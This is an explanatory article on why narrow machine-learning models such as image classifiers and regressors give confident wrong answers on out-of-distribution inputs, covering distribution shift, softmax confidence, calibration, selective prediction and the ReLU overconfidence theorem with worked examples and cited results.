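# Why Narrow AI Models Fail Silently Outside Their Training Data

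## What does it mean for a model to fail silently?

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples. Engineers collect inputs with their correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match most of those answers. A narrow model maps one kind of input to one kind of output, such as a chest X-ray to a diagnosis or today's weather to tomorrow's. It can be very accurate on inputs that resemble its training examples but badly wrong on other inputs. It fails silently when it gives a wrong answer with no error message, no warning and no clear drop in its reported confidence.

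Take a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, and suppose that its engineers trained it only on photographs of cats and dogs. Someone gives it a photograph of an airplane. It returns "dog", with a confidence of 90%. (The figures are imaginary, to keep the arithmetic small.)

### Why there is an answer at all

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) defines a trained classifier as a function that maps every input to a set of probabilities over a fixed number of labels. A classifier for cats and dogs typically takes in a picture as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It multiplies and adds these through many layers to produce one probability for "cat" and one for "dog". An airplane photograph of the same size is also 150,528 numbers, so the classifier runs the same arithmetic and still gives probabilities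 for "cat" and "dog". An input in the wrong format, such as a sound file, does stop the program, but the program checks only the format of the data and not what the picture shows.

Before anyone uses the classifier, its engineers test it on photographs that they held back from training. Suppose it labels 97 in 100 of these correctly. The held-back photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so 97% estimates how often the model is right on that population of photographs and answers, called its *training distribution*. The score doesn't measure how the model handles airplanes, because the test had none in it. It can also be misleading if the collection was unrepresentative to begin with. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples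 from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, diet and hormone levels, without detecting the disease.

An input that comes from a different population than the training examples is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD because it looks much like the animals in the training set, and the airplane is far OOD.

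### How the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. According to the textbook, the most widely studied kind is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be given cartoons, but it should still label a cartoon cat as a cat. Formally, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input x, stays the same.

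Class frequencies can change too. In the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* course notes, the data go from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of cats and 80% of dogs, its overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 81.5%, even though its accuracy on each class stays the same. This is called *label shift*. The class frequencies, p(y), change, while the distribution of pictures within each class, p(x|y), does not.

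In *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer changes. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so a model that learned the local word in one region will be wrong about the same can in another. Concept shift is hard to spot because the inputs may look exactly as they did before. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the photographs stay the same, so nothing in the photographs could reveal the change. It concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new data relate.

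The airplane belongs to a class that was not in the training data, a case that many researchers call *semantic shift*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the model should not make any prediction in this case. The classifier might label a cartoon cat correctly, but it cannot label an airplane correctly because "airplane" is not on its list of possible answers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes the same distinction between a bicycle, when the system has no bicycle category, and familiar objects at night, when the only concern is that accuracy will drop.

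The names for these shifts are not settled. The Pennsylvania notes call the move to 90% dogs "subpopulation shift", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for changes over time in the distribution of labels. Real changes also mix these types. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner may begin to see older patients in the same year.

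### From raw scores to confidence

The last hidden layer of the classifier holds a list of numbers, the *features*, from which the network computes one raw score per class, a *logit*. For a clear photograph of a dog, the logits might be 1 for cat and 4 for dog. The *softmax* formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives 2.7 for cat and 54.6 for dog, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6 divided by 57.3, or 95%. The largest probability is the classifier's *confidence*. For the airplane, the logits might be 0.5 for cat and 2.7 for dog, and the same calculation gives "dog" a probability of 90%. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither".

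A confidence of 90% can be taken at face value only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.9 and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05. The 2017 paper found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some newer model families were both accurate and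 well calibrated.

A well-calibrated model can still fail silently. If it gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, but the 50 wrong answers carry the same 95% confidence as the right ones. For this reason, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) treats preventing silent failures as a separate task from calibration. Calibration is also an average over a population, like the test score, so it may not hold on a different population. A classifier can be right about 90% of the pet images it labels with 90% confidence and wrong about every airplane image it labels with the same confidence.

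In *selective prediction*, a system outputs its answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*). For example, a system might classify ten pet photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and be wrong on those at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. If it answers all ten, its error rate is 30%. With a threshold of 0.80, it answers six, gets one of them wrong (17%), and passes four to a person, including two it had right. The share it answers, here 60%, is its *coverage*.

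Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this trade on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method reduced the error to 2%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, while the model still answered almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how the method performs on data other than ImageNet photographs. The airplane, at 90%, would still pass a threshold of 0.80. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers under growing distribution shift and found that abstention became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones, until the classifiers were "over-confidently wrong".

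Researchers use *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. When the task is to spot unfamiliar inputs, AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three pet photographs have confidences of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.70, and two airplane photographs have 0.90 and 0.60. The pet scores higher in five of the six pet-airplane pairs, all except the 0.70 pet and the 0.90 airplane, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used AUROC this way to evaluate softmax confidence, with ordinary test images as the familiar inputs and other images and noise as the unfamiliar ones.

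AUROC can also measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A method may do well at one task and poorly at the other. Shin and Kim report that scores designed to spot unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than plain softmax confidence at predicting a classifier's mistakes. AUROC also depends only on order, so an engineer can't use it to decide where to put the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the system in the example accepts one of the airplanes and sends one of the pets to a person.

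### Loud failures and silent ones

Ordinary software often fails loudly. A compiler catches many bugs before the program runs, such as a function receiving the wrong type of input, and other bugs trigger warnings or exceptions at run time. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts this with machine learning systems, which depend strongly on the properties of their inputs and tend to fail silently.

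Suppose a company uses the cat-and-dog classifier to file its customers' pictures. If the server crashes, nobody gets an answer and an engineer hears about it within the hour. If a customer uploads a sound file, the program refuses it. If the classifier labels the airplane picture "dog" with 55% confidence, the score is under the threshold and a person checks the picture, so the mistake causes only a short delay. If the confidence is 90%, the program puts the picture in the dog folder and nobody is alerted.

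Which of the last two outcomes occurs depends partly on the check around the model. Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score. In one of their examples, two methods score the same model's wrong prediction on the same medical image. Plain softmax gave a low confidence score, which flagged the error. A rival method, designed to produce better confidence scores, gave a high score and missed it.

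A silent error does more harm than an obvious one, first because people act on it. Deployed vision models accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim note, so a confident mistake goes straight into the next step. The mistake does little harm in a photo album, but in a treatment decision it means the patient gets the wrong treatment or none.

The error also lasts longer. Someone needs the right answers to find out that the model's are wrong, and Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that these are often missing or delayed once a model is in use. If the model labels ten airplanes a day as dogs and the first customer complains after 30 days, someone has to find 300 errors without a list of them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a single related incident, in which the language model had changed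 rather than the data. In March 2023, developers who used GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface reported unannounced changes in its behaviour. Their forum reports came about 168 hours (one week) after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

Engineers can also make a system refer too many cases to people. With the threshold at 0.98, the classifier in the ten-photograph example labels one photograph itself and refers the other nine, including six it had classified correctly. A company that pays people to review those nine will be tempted to lower the threshold again.

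### How the problem entered AI safety

Concern about silent failure came into AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. One of the five was robustness to distributional change, the problem that arises when engineers train a model on one distribution and use it on another, with few or no correct answers to check it against. The section on this problem drew on older work in fields such as anomaly detection and hypothesis testing. Its goal is a model that often performs well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

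"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives both real and hypothetical examples. Several of the researchers had trained speech recognition systems on clean recordings and found that they transcribed noisy ones very poorly, often with high confidence. The hypothetical examples include a wrong medical diagnosis so confident that no one flags the case for human inspection, and a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and washes one with soap. Amodei and colleagues also worried that safety checks that are themselves trained models, such as a vision system that confirms a route is clear, "may fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. A second model used as a safeguard for the first can therefore have the same weakness.

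*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* borrows the idea of a contract from software design, where it means a statement of what a component will do and under which conditions. Most machine learning systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. The paper calls that condition difficult to check and rare in practice.

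Even when a model has no prospect of answering accurately on new data, it may still be possible to estimate that its error rate there is high. The cat-and-dog classifier would not have to be taught about airplanes if its estimated error on them were high. But such estimates need assumptions of their own. Methods based on covariate shift, for example, assume that the relation between input and answer has stayed the same, which no one can test without the answers. The paper warned that this too could lead to silent failures. As a first experiment, it proposed a speech system, trained on a standard dataset, whose confidence would stay well calibrated on noisy and accented speech even where its transcripts were poor.

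## Why does nothing in a classifier register an unfamiliar input?

Ordinary training does not tie a classifier's confidence to how familiar an input is, so the confidence does not warn people about unfamiliar inputs. Engineers train a network to tell its classes apart, which it can do without measuring how unusual an input is. The softmax formula then discards some of the information that might have served as a warning. For one common family of networks, mathematicians can prove that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far enough from the training data.

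### Training fits the label, not the input

For each training photograph, the training procedure computes a penalty from the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This penalty, called the *cross-entropy loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For a dog photograph, the penalty is 0.05 if the network gave "dog" 95%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network to lower the average penalty over all the training photographs, and repeats this many times.

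The penalty depends only on p(y|x), the probability of a label given a picture, and not on p(x), the probability of the picture itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) calls this discriminative modelling and contrasts it with generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs. A discriminative classifier can reach the lowest possible penalty without estimating p(x), so it may contain no number that measures how usual a picture is.

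Suppose a classifier assigns a single measurement x to class A or class B, and every training example lies between −2 and 2. In the trained model, the logit for A minus the logit for B is 2x, so softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 0, each class gets 50%. At x = 2, the edge of the data, the model is 98.2% confident in A. At x = 5, its confidence is above 99.99%, which is higher than at any point in its training data, even though no training example is near 5.

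The loss doesn't constrain the model's output at x = 5, because training computes it only at the training examples. A second model could have the same gap up to x = 2 and a constant gap of 4 from there on. A third could have the same gap up to x = 2 and then a falling gap of 8 − 2x. All three models have exactly the same loss, since they agree at every training example. At x = 5, the first gives A a probability of more than 99.99%, the second gives A 98.2%, and the third gives B 88.1%. Which model an engineer gets depends on the form of the model and the details of training.

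The first model is also right about the labels. Suppose that the measurements in class A follow a bell curve centred on 1 and those in class B follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the training set includes only values between −2 and 2. Then a gap of 2x is correct everywhere, including at x = 5. There, the height of A's curve is about 0.00013 and the height of B's is about 0.000000006. Both are close to zero, so almost no input of either class falls there. But A's curve is still about 22,000 times higher, and p(y|x) depends only on the ratio. If the input belongs to one of the two classes, A is by far the better answer. If it belongs to neither, like the airplane given to the cat-and-dog classifier, the ratio is meaningless. The tiny heights were evidence that the input was unfamiliar, but the ratio doesn't preserve how small they were.

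### Softmax keeps only the differences

Softmax performs a similar cancellation on the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88.1%, and so do logits of 102 and 100, or −98 and −100. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies each exponential by e^100, and dividing by their sum cancels that factor.

Softmax gives the same confidence for all three pairs of logits, though they would describe very different situations if a logit measured the amount of evidence for a class. Logits of 102 and 100 would then mean an enormous amount of evidence for both classes, and −98 and −100 would mean that the input looks like neither. The airplane in the earlier example had logits of 0.5 for "cat" and 2.7 for "dog", which gave "dog" 90%. Logits of −9.5 and −7.3 would also have given "dog" 90%.

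The same cancellation affects training. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits does not change it. Training therefore does not directly push the total of the logits to track familiarity, although the total may happen to do so.

Researchers often distinguish two kinds of uncertainty to describe what a classifier lacks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate them with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network should be unsure about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 because the two classes overlap (*aleatoric* uncertainty), and about a picture of clothing because it has learned nothing about such pictures (*epistemic* uncertainty). A softmax layer can learn to express the first kind because the training set contains ambiguous digits, and a confident answer to them raises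 the loss. It has no comparable examples for learning the second. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects about a dozen published statements to this effect, several of them categorical.

Pearce and colleagues agree about the softmax layer in isolation, but they note that the rest of the network could in principle give it numbers that keep confidence low on strange inputs. So it matters which features the rest of the network learns.

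### Features that separate the known classes

Training shapes the features in the last hidden layer only through their effect on the loss. If the cat-and-dog classifier had a feature for propellers, it would be zero on every training photograph, because none of them shows a propeller. Training corrects each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so it would never correct the weights connecting this feature to the two logits. Those weights would keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if the engineers penalised large weights. In practice, such a feature is unlikely to develop.

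Training a network to tell cats from dogs does little to make it detect fur, because both animals have it. This is true even though fur is in nearly every training photograph and would separate pets from airplanes very well. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter that training optimises to remove everything except the features that distinguish its classes.

Two pictures that look entirely different to a person can produce the same features in a classifier. If an airplane's nose activates the same features as a dog's snout, the network computes the same logits for both, and no calculation on those features can tell them apart. This also limits detectors that engineers add to a trained classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction,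 not whether it came from the training distribution.

Filtering can lower confidence as well as raise it. An unfamiliar picture often lacks the patterns that the features respond to, so the features tend to be small or appear in unusual combinations. Small features bring the logits closer together, which reduces the largest softmax probability. Pearce and colleagues looked for this effect in a network trained on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They generated more than 100 million random pictures of that size and selected the ones with the highest confidence for each digit. The selected pictures were noisy, but all contained shapes that resembled the training digits.

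This means that confidence outside the training data carries some information, but as a side effect of learning to separate classes. The loss does not enforce this effect, and how much it helps on real photographs is an empirical question.

### Why confidence can rise without limit

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that the side effect must eventually fail in a large family of networks, those built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For almost any input x, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as x is multiplied by a growing factor α, which is like turning up a picture's brightness without limit.

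The proof starts from the fact that each hidden unit is either on, and passes its number along, or off, and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N such patterns, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula for the logits. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

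As α grows, the input moves outward from zero along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the input can't leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input changes region only finitely many times and then stays in the last one.

In that last region, the logit of each class is a slope times α plus a constant. As α grows, the class with the largest slope eventually has the highest logit, and its lead over every other class keeps growing linearly, so softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 0.3α and the logit for "dog" is 0.2α + 5. At α = 1 the network predicts "dog" with 99.3% confidence. At α = 50 the two logits are equal and the confidence is 50%. At α = 100 the network predicts "cat" with 99.3% confidence, and at α = 200 its confidence is above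 99.9999%. Confidence can therefore fall for a while as α grows, but it eventually rises toward 100%.

"Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. The theorem also requires that no region's formula give two classes identical weights. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The proof does not depend on the training data or the network's accuracy, so more data of the same kind or a better test score would not remove the effect.

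Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version of this result in which a single feature of the input grows while the others stay the same. It requires somewhat stronger conditions, namely that in the last region the growing feature affects every logit, and each one differently. This version fits tables of patient data better than pictures. If a nurse enters a weight in grams instead of kilograms, one number becomes a thousand times too large and the rest of the record looks normal.

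### How far is far enough?

The theorem guarantees high confidence at some distance, but that distance could be too great to matter, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied each image of random noise by a growing factor and recorded the smallest factor at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They repeated this 10,000 times for networks trained on each of four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs of objects in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or a hundred (CIFAR-100).

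The median factor was only 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. The researchers also ran the test on networks they had trained specifically to resist the problem. Half of the training pictures for these networks were noise, and training pushed the networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes for each noise picture and for slightly altered versions of it.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary network | Over 95% confident after clipping | Median factor, noise-trained network | Over 95% confident after clipping |
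|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10^15 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Noise training moved the point of near-certainty farther out on three of the four datasets, and by a very large amount on one of them. But every network still reached 99.9% confidence at some factor, as the theorem requires.

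Pixel brightness has a maximum, which Hein and colleagues set at 1, so a real picture can't be scaled up forever and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Most of the scaled noise pictures exceeded this maximum and so were not valid images. For the columns on clipping, the researchers cut every value above 1 back to 1 and measured confidence again. At a factor of 8.1, this makes about seven values in eight fully bright. The ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on nearly all the clipped pictures. Valid images that contain nothing recognisable can therefore get very high confidence, but unlike an airplane photograph, these images were constructed by a search for high confidence.

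Pearce and colleagues take the objection further. They think the usual diagrams of the problem, which show two-dimensional data with confidence rising toward the edges, are misleading. In two dimensions, the network has no real features to extract, and the most obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example. Neither is true of images. It isn't even clear that a brightened digit should count as unfamiliar, since it is still the same digit. On this view, the theorem is correct but explains little about why a classifier mislabels a photograph from an unrelated collection.

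That seems right for photographs, but many narrow models have inputs without a natural maximum, such as time, money or the concentration of a substance in blood. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that take time as an input and predict how a patient's disease will develop. Although the theorem concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, predictions in the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data already reached their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the time points the model had been given.

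### Why rescaling the output does not help

The standard fix for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues popularised in a 2017 paper on calibration. Engineers divide all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and so lowers confidence. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

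Dividing the gap by a constant T doesn't stop it from growing without limit. If T is 10, the input merely has to move roughly ten times as far before confidence reaches the same level. In the one-dimensional example, the model is also more confident at the unfamiliar input, x = 5, than at the familiar one, x = 2, whatever temperature the engineers choose. With T = 5, confidence falls from 98.2% to 69.0% at x = 2 and from above 99.99% to 88.1% at x = 5. A temperature high enough to bring the unfamiliar input down to 60% brings the familiar one down to 54%. A confidence threshold below which the system abstains has the same defect, because it relies on the same number.

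Adding a third class, "neither", and training it on a variety of unrelated pictures helps with only some distant inputs. In the last region the logit for "neither" is also a slope times α plus a constant, so it ends up highest only if it happens to have the largest slope. Rashid and colleagues tested this with extremely distant inputs, made by multiplying noise by 10,000 or by moving it that far in a random direction. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the distant inputs. On MNIST, a network with an extra class accepted none of the multiplied noise but 99.9% of the noise moved in a random direction.

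Their own remedy was to compute the extra logit from the squares of the features. A squared quantity eventually exceeds any quantity that grows linearly, so the extra class has the largest logit far from the data. In the same test, this version accepted none of the distant inputs. The remedy changes how the network computes a logit, whereas temperature scaling adjusts the logits afterwards.

Combining several networks doesn't provide a guarantee either. Engineers often train networks separately, group them into an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under their conditions, several common uncertainty scores for such ensembles settle at a fixed value as a feature grows. That value may be high if the networks disagree, but it doesn't keep rising as the input becomes less familiar. Their plots of a small synthetic dataset showed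 wide areas of constant certainty far past the data, although an ensemble trained to have diverse members showed less of this.

### Models whose confidence falls

Other models behave differently on inputs far from their training data. In a *radial basis function* network, each training example adds a bump to the logits that is highest at the example and falls with distance. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

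For comparison, suppose the logit for A in the one-dimensional problem is a single bump of height 4 centered at x = 2, with the formula 4e^(−(x − 2)²), and the logit for B is the same bump centered at x = −2. At x = 2 this model is 98.2% confident in A, the same as the earlier model, but its confidence falls to 81.3% at x = 3, 51.8% at x = 4, and 50.01% at x = 5.

Hein and colleagues proved that this always happens, and calculated how far away an input has to be. With K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

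(1/γ) · ln( a / ln(1 + Kε) ).

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fall off, and a measures how strongly they favour one class over another. In the example, γ = 1, a = 8 and K = 2. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 2.45, so both probabilities are between 49% and 51% for any input beyond x = 4.45.

The rise in confidence is therefore a property of certain models, not of learning from examples in general, since both models in the comparison could come from the same data and the same loss. But radial basis functions also have weaknesses. The formula uses the distance between raw inputs, and two photographs of the same dog can be far apart by that measure if one is shifted by a few pixels. A network of this kind that worked directly on pixels might therefore drop to chance on ordinary pet pictures. Its 50% is also ambiguous, because the model in the example gives 50% at x = 0, where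 the classes overlap, and almost the same at x = 5, where there are no data. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

Many modern networks fall outside the ReLU theorem because they use smoother units such as the GELU. The GELU behaves like a ReLU for large inputs, but in 2021 Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extended to it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which the output of a GELU network kept growing in magnitude in both directions, even though a single GELU grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

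*Layer normalisation* makes a bigger difference. For every input, it rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread, so the layers after it can't receive arbitrarily large values. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation, a related technique, doesn't bound the logits because it rescales with statistics from the training data, so an input far from that data can still produce very large values. Even with layer normalisation, the bound may be high. If the gap between two logits can never exceed 10, confidence can still be above 99.99%.

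### When the output is a number

Many narrow models predict a quantity, such as a temperature or a dose, rather than a class. This is called *regression*. Training usually penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, again only at the training examples. The finished model returns one number, with no softmax and no confidence, so it lacks even the imperfect signal that a classifier provides.

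Suppose a model learns to predict height from age using data on children aged 2 to 10, and fits a line that starts at 86 cm at age 2 and rises by 6.5 cm a year. For a 30-year-old it predicts 268 cm, which a simple check for impossible values would catch. For a 20-year-old it predicts 203 cm. This prediction would pass the check because some people are that tall, though it is badly wrong for most adults.

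Real networks do extrapolate in this way. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, a plain network typically continued its trend from near the edge of the data. This is correct for the straight line but wrong for the other two, and the output doesn't indicate which case applies. The researchers describe how this could become dangerous in a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images, because unusually bright pixels could lead it to output an extreme voltage.

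When Ziomek and colleagues added a single layer normalisation to a network, its outputs levelled off outside the training data. They also proved that the expected output of such a network stays within a fixed bound for every input, at least if the network is infinitely wide and trained until it stops improving. They acknowledge that a bounded answer may still be wrong, since in some problems the trend in the data continues beyond it.

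They then tested the idea on a dataset of 45,730 protein structures, where the models had to predict a measure of structural difference from nine physical and chemical properties. They trained the models only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and used the larger ones for the out-of-distribution test. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. On small proteins held back from training, a plain network scored 0.58 and networks with layer normalisation scored 0.59 or 0.60. On the large proteins, the plain network fell to 0.31, while the others fell only to 0.50. XGBoost, a popular method built from decision trees, scored 0.61 on the small proteins and 0.27 on the large ones. A comparison on small proteins alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

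Networks with very many input values may fail less visibly. Ziomek and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and co-workers (2023) in which the answers of such networks to unfamiliar inputs tended toward the constant that would have minimised error on the training set. For squared error, that constant is the average of the training answers. A blood pressure model that behaved this way would return a roughly average blood pressure for a patient unlike any in its training data, and the figure would look normal.

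## Does confidence really stay the same?

In measurements, a neural network's average confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, although people often say it stays the same. The drop gives some warning, but it is often too small for a confidence threshold to catch most unfamiliar inputs. When familiar objects appear under changed conditions, confidence also tends to fall more slowly than accuracy.

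### How far it falls

Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of ordinary networks on images from outside their training data. Their ten-class CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its test photographs, 8.87% of which it mislabelled. Its average confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, drops of about 15 and 12 points. Confidence on the house numbers was still well above 10%, the minimum for a ten-class network, even though none of the ten classes is right for a house number.

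The table compares this network with one trained on handwritten digits. The last column gives the share of images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the network's own test images.

| Training data | Test images | Average confidence | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its own test photographs | 94.9% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 71.5% |
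| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Digits | Its own test digits | 99.1% | 95% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| Digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 12.1% |
| Digits | Grey photographs of objects | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| Digits | Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 0.0% |

For the digit network, low confidence is a good way to detect photographs and noise but a mediocre way to detect letters, which share many strokes with digits. For the CIFAR-10 network, it is a poor way to detect anything in the table. How strange an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict confidence either. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about photographs of other objects, while the digit network was least confident about noise. An engineer who tested only one kind of unfamiliar image could therefore be misled about how well confidence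 detects other kinds.

### What a threshold catches

Suppose a system built on the CIFAR-10 network receives 10,000 images, of which 200 are house numbers. With the threshold from the table, the system flags about 43 of the house numbers and accepts the other 157. It also flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 familiar images, so only about 8% of the roughly 533 alarms are for house numbers. House numbers make up 1.7% of the images the system accepts, compared with 2.0% without the threshold.

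Some of the other 490 alarms are still useful, because a network is wrong more often on familiar images when its confidence is low. But a reviewer who sees eleven familiar images for every house number may not realise that a new kind of input has arrived.

The AUROC for house numbers was 0.85, which seems much better than a 78.3% pass rate. The two figures differ because AUROC averages over all pairs of a familiar image and a house number, while the threshold has to be low enough to accept nearly all familiar images. For example, suppose 17 of 20 familiar images have a confidence of 0.99, the other three have 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, and every house number has 0.85. Then 18 of the 20 familiar images score higher than the house numbers, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images can't be higher than 0.80, so every house number passes it.

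### Why it falls at all

Ordinary training never rewards low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it is surprising that confidence helps detect them at all. Pearce and colleagues set out to explain why it does. On common image benchmarks, softmax confidence had detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed specifically to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points.

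Part of the explanation is the size of the features. Apart from a small constant, each logit is the length of the feature list (the square root of the sum of its squares) times the length of the class's weight list times the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The feature list's length measures how strongly the features respond, and the angle measures how well their pattern fits the class. Halving all the features halves every logit. For the earlier dog photograph, with logits of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", this lowers confidence from 95% to 82%. Shrinking the features to a tenth of their size would lower it to 57%.

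Pearce and colleagues showed this effect in a small network trained on three of the ten digits. For six sample digits, feature lengths ranged from 8.1 to 10.0, and confidence was about 100% for each. For four pictures of clothing, the lengths were 3.9, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.3, and the confidences were 99.4%, 68.1%, 55.9% and 61.1%. Confidence was generally lower when the features were shorter, but the network still labelled one piece of clothing as a digit with near certainty.

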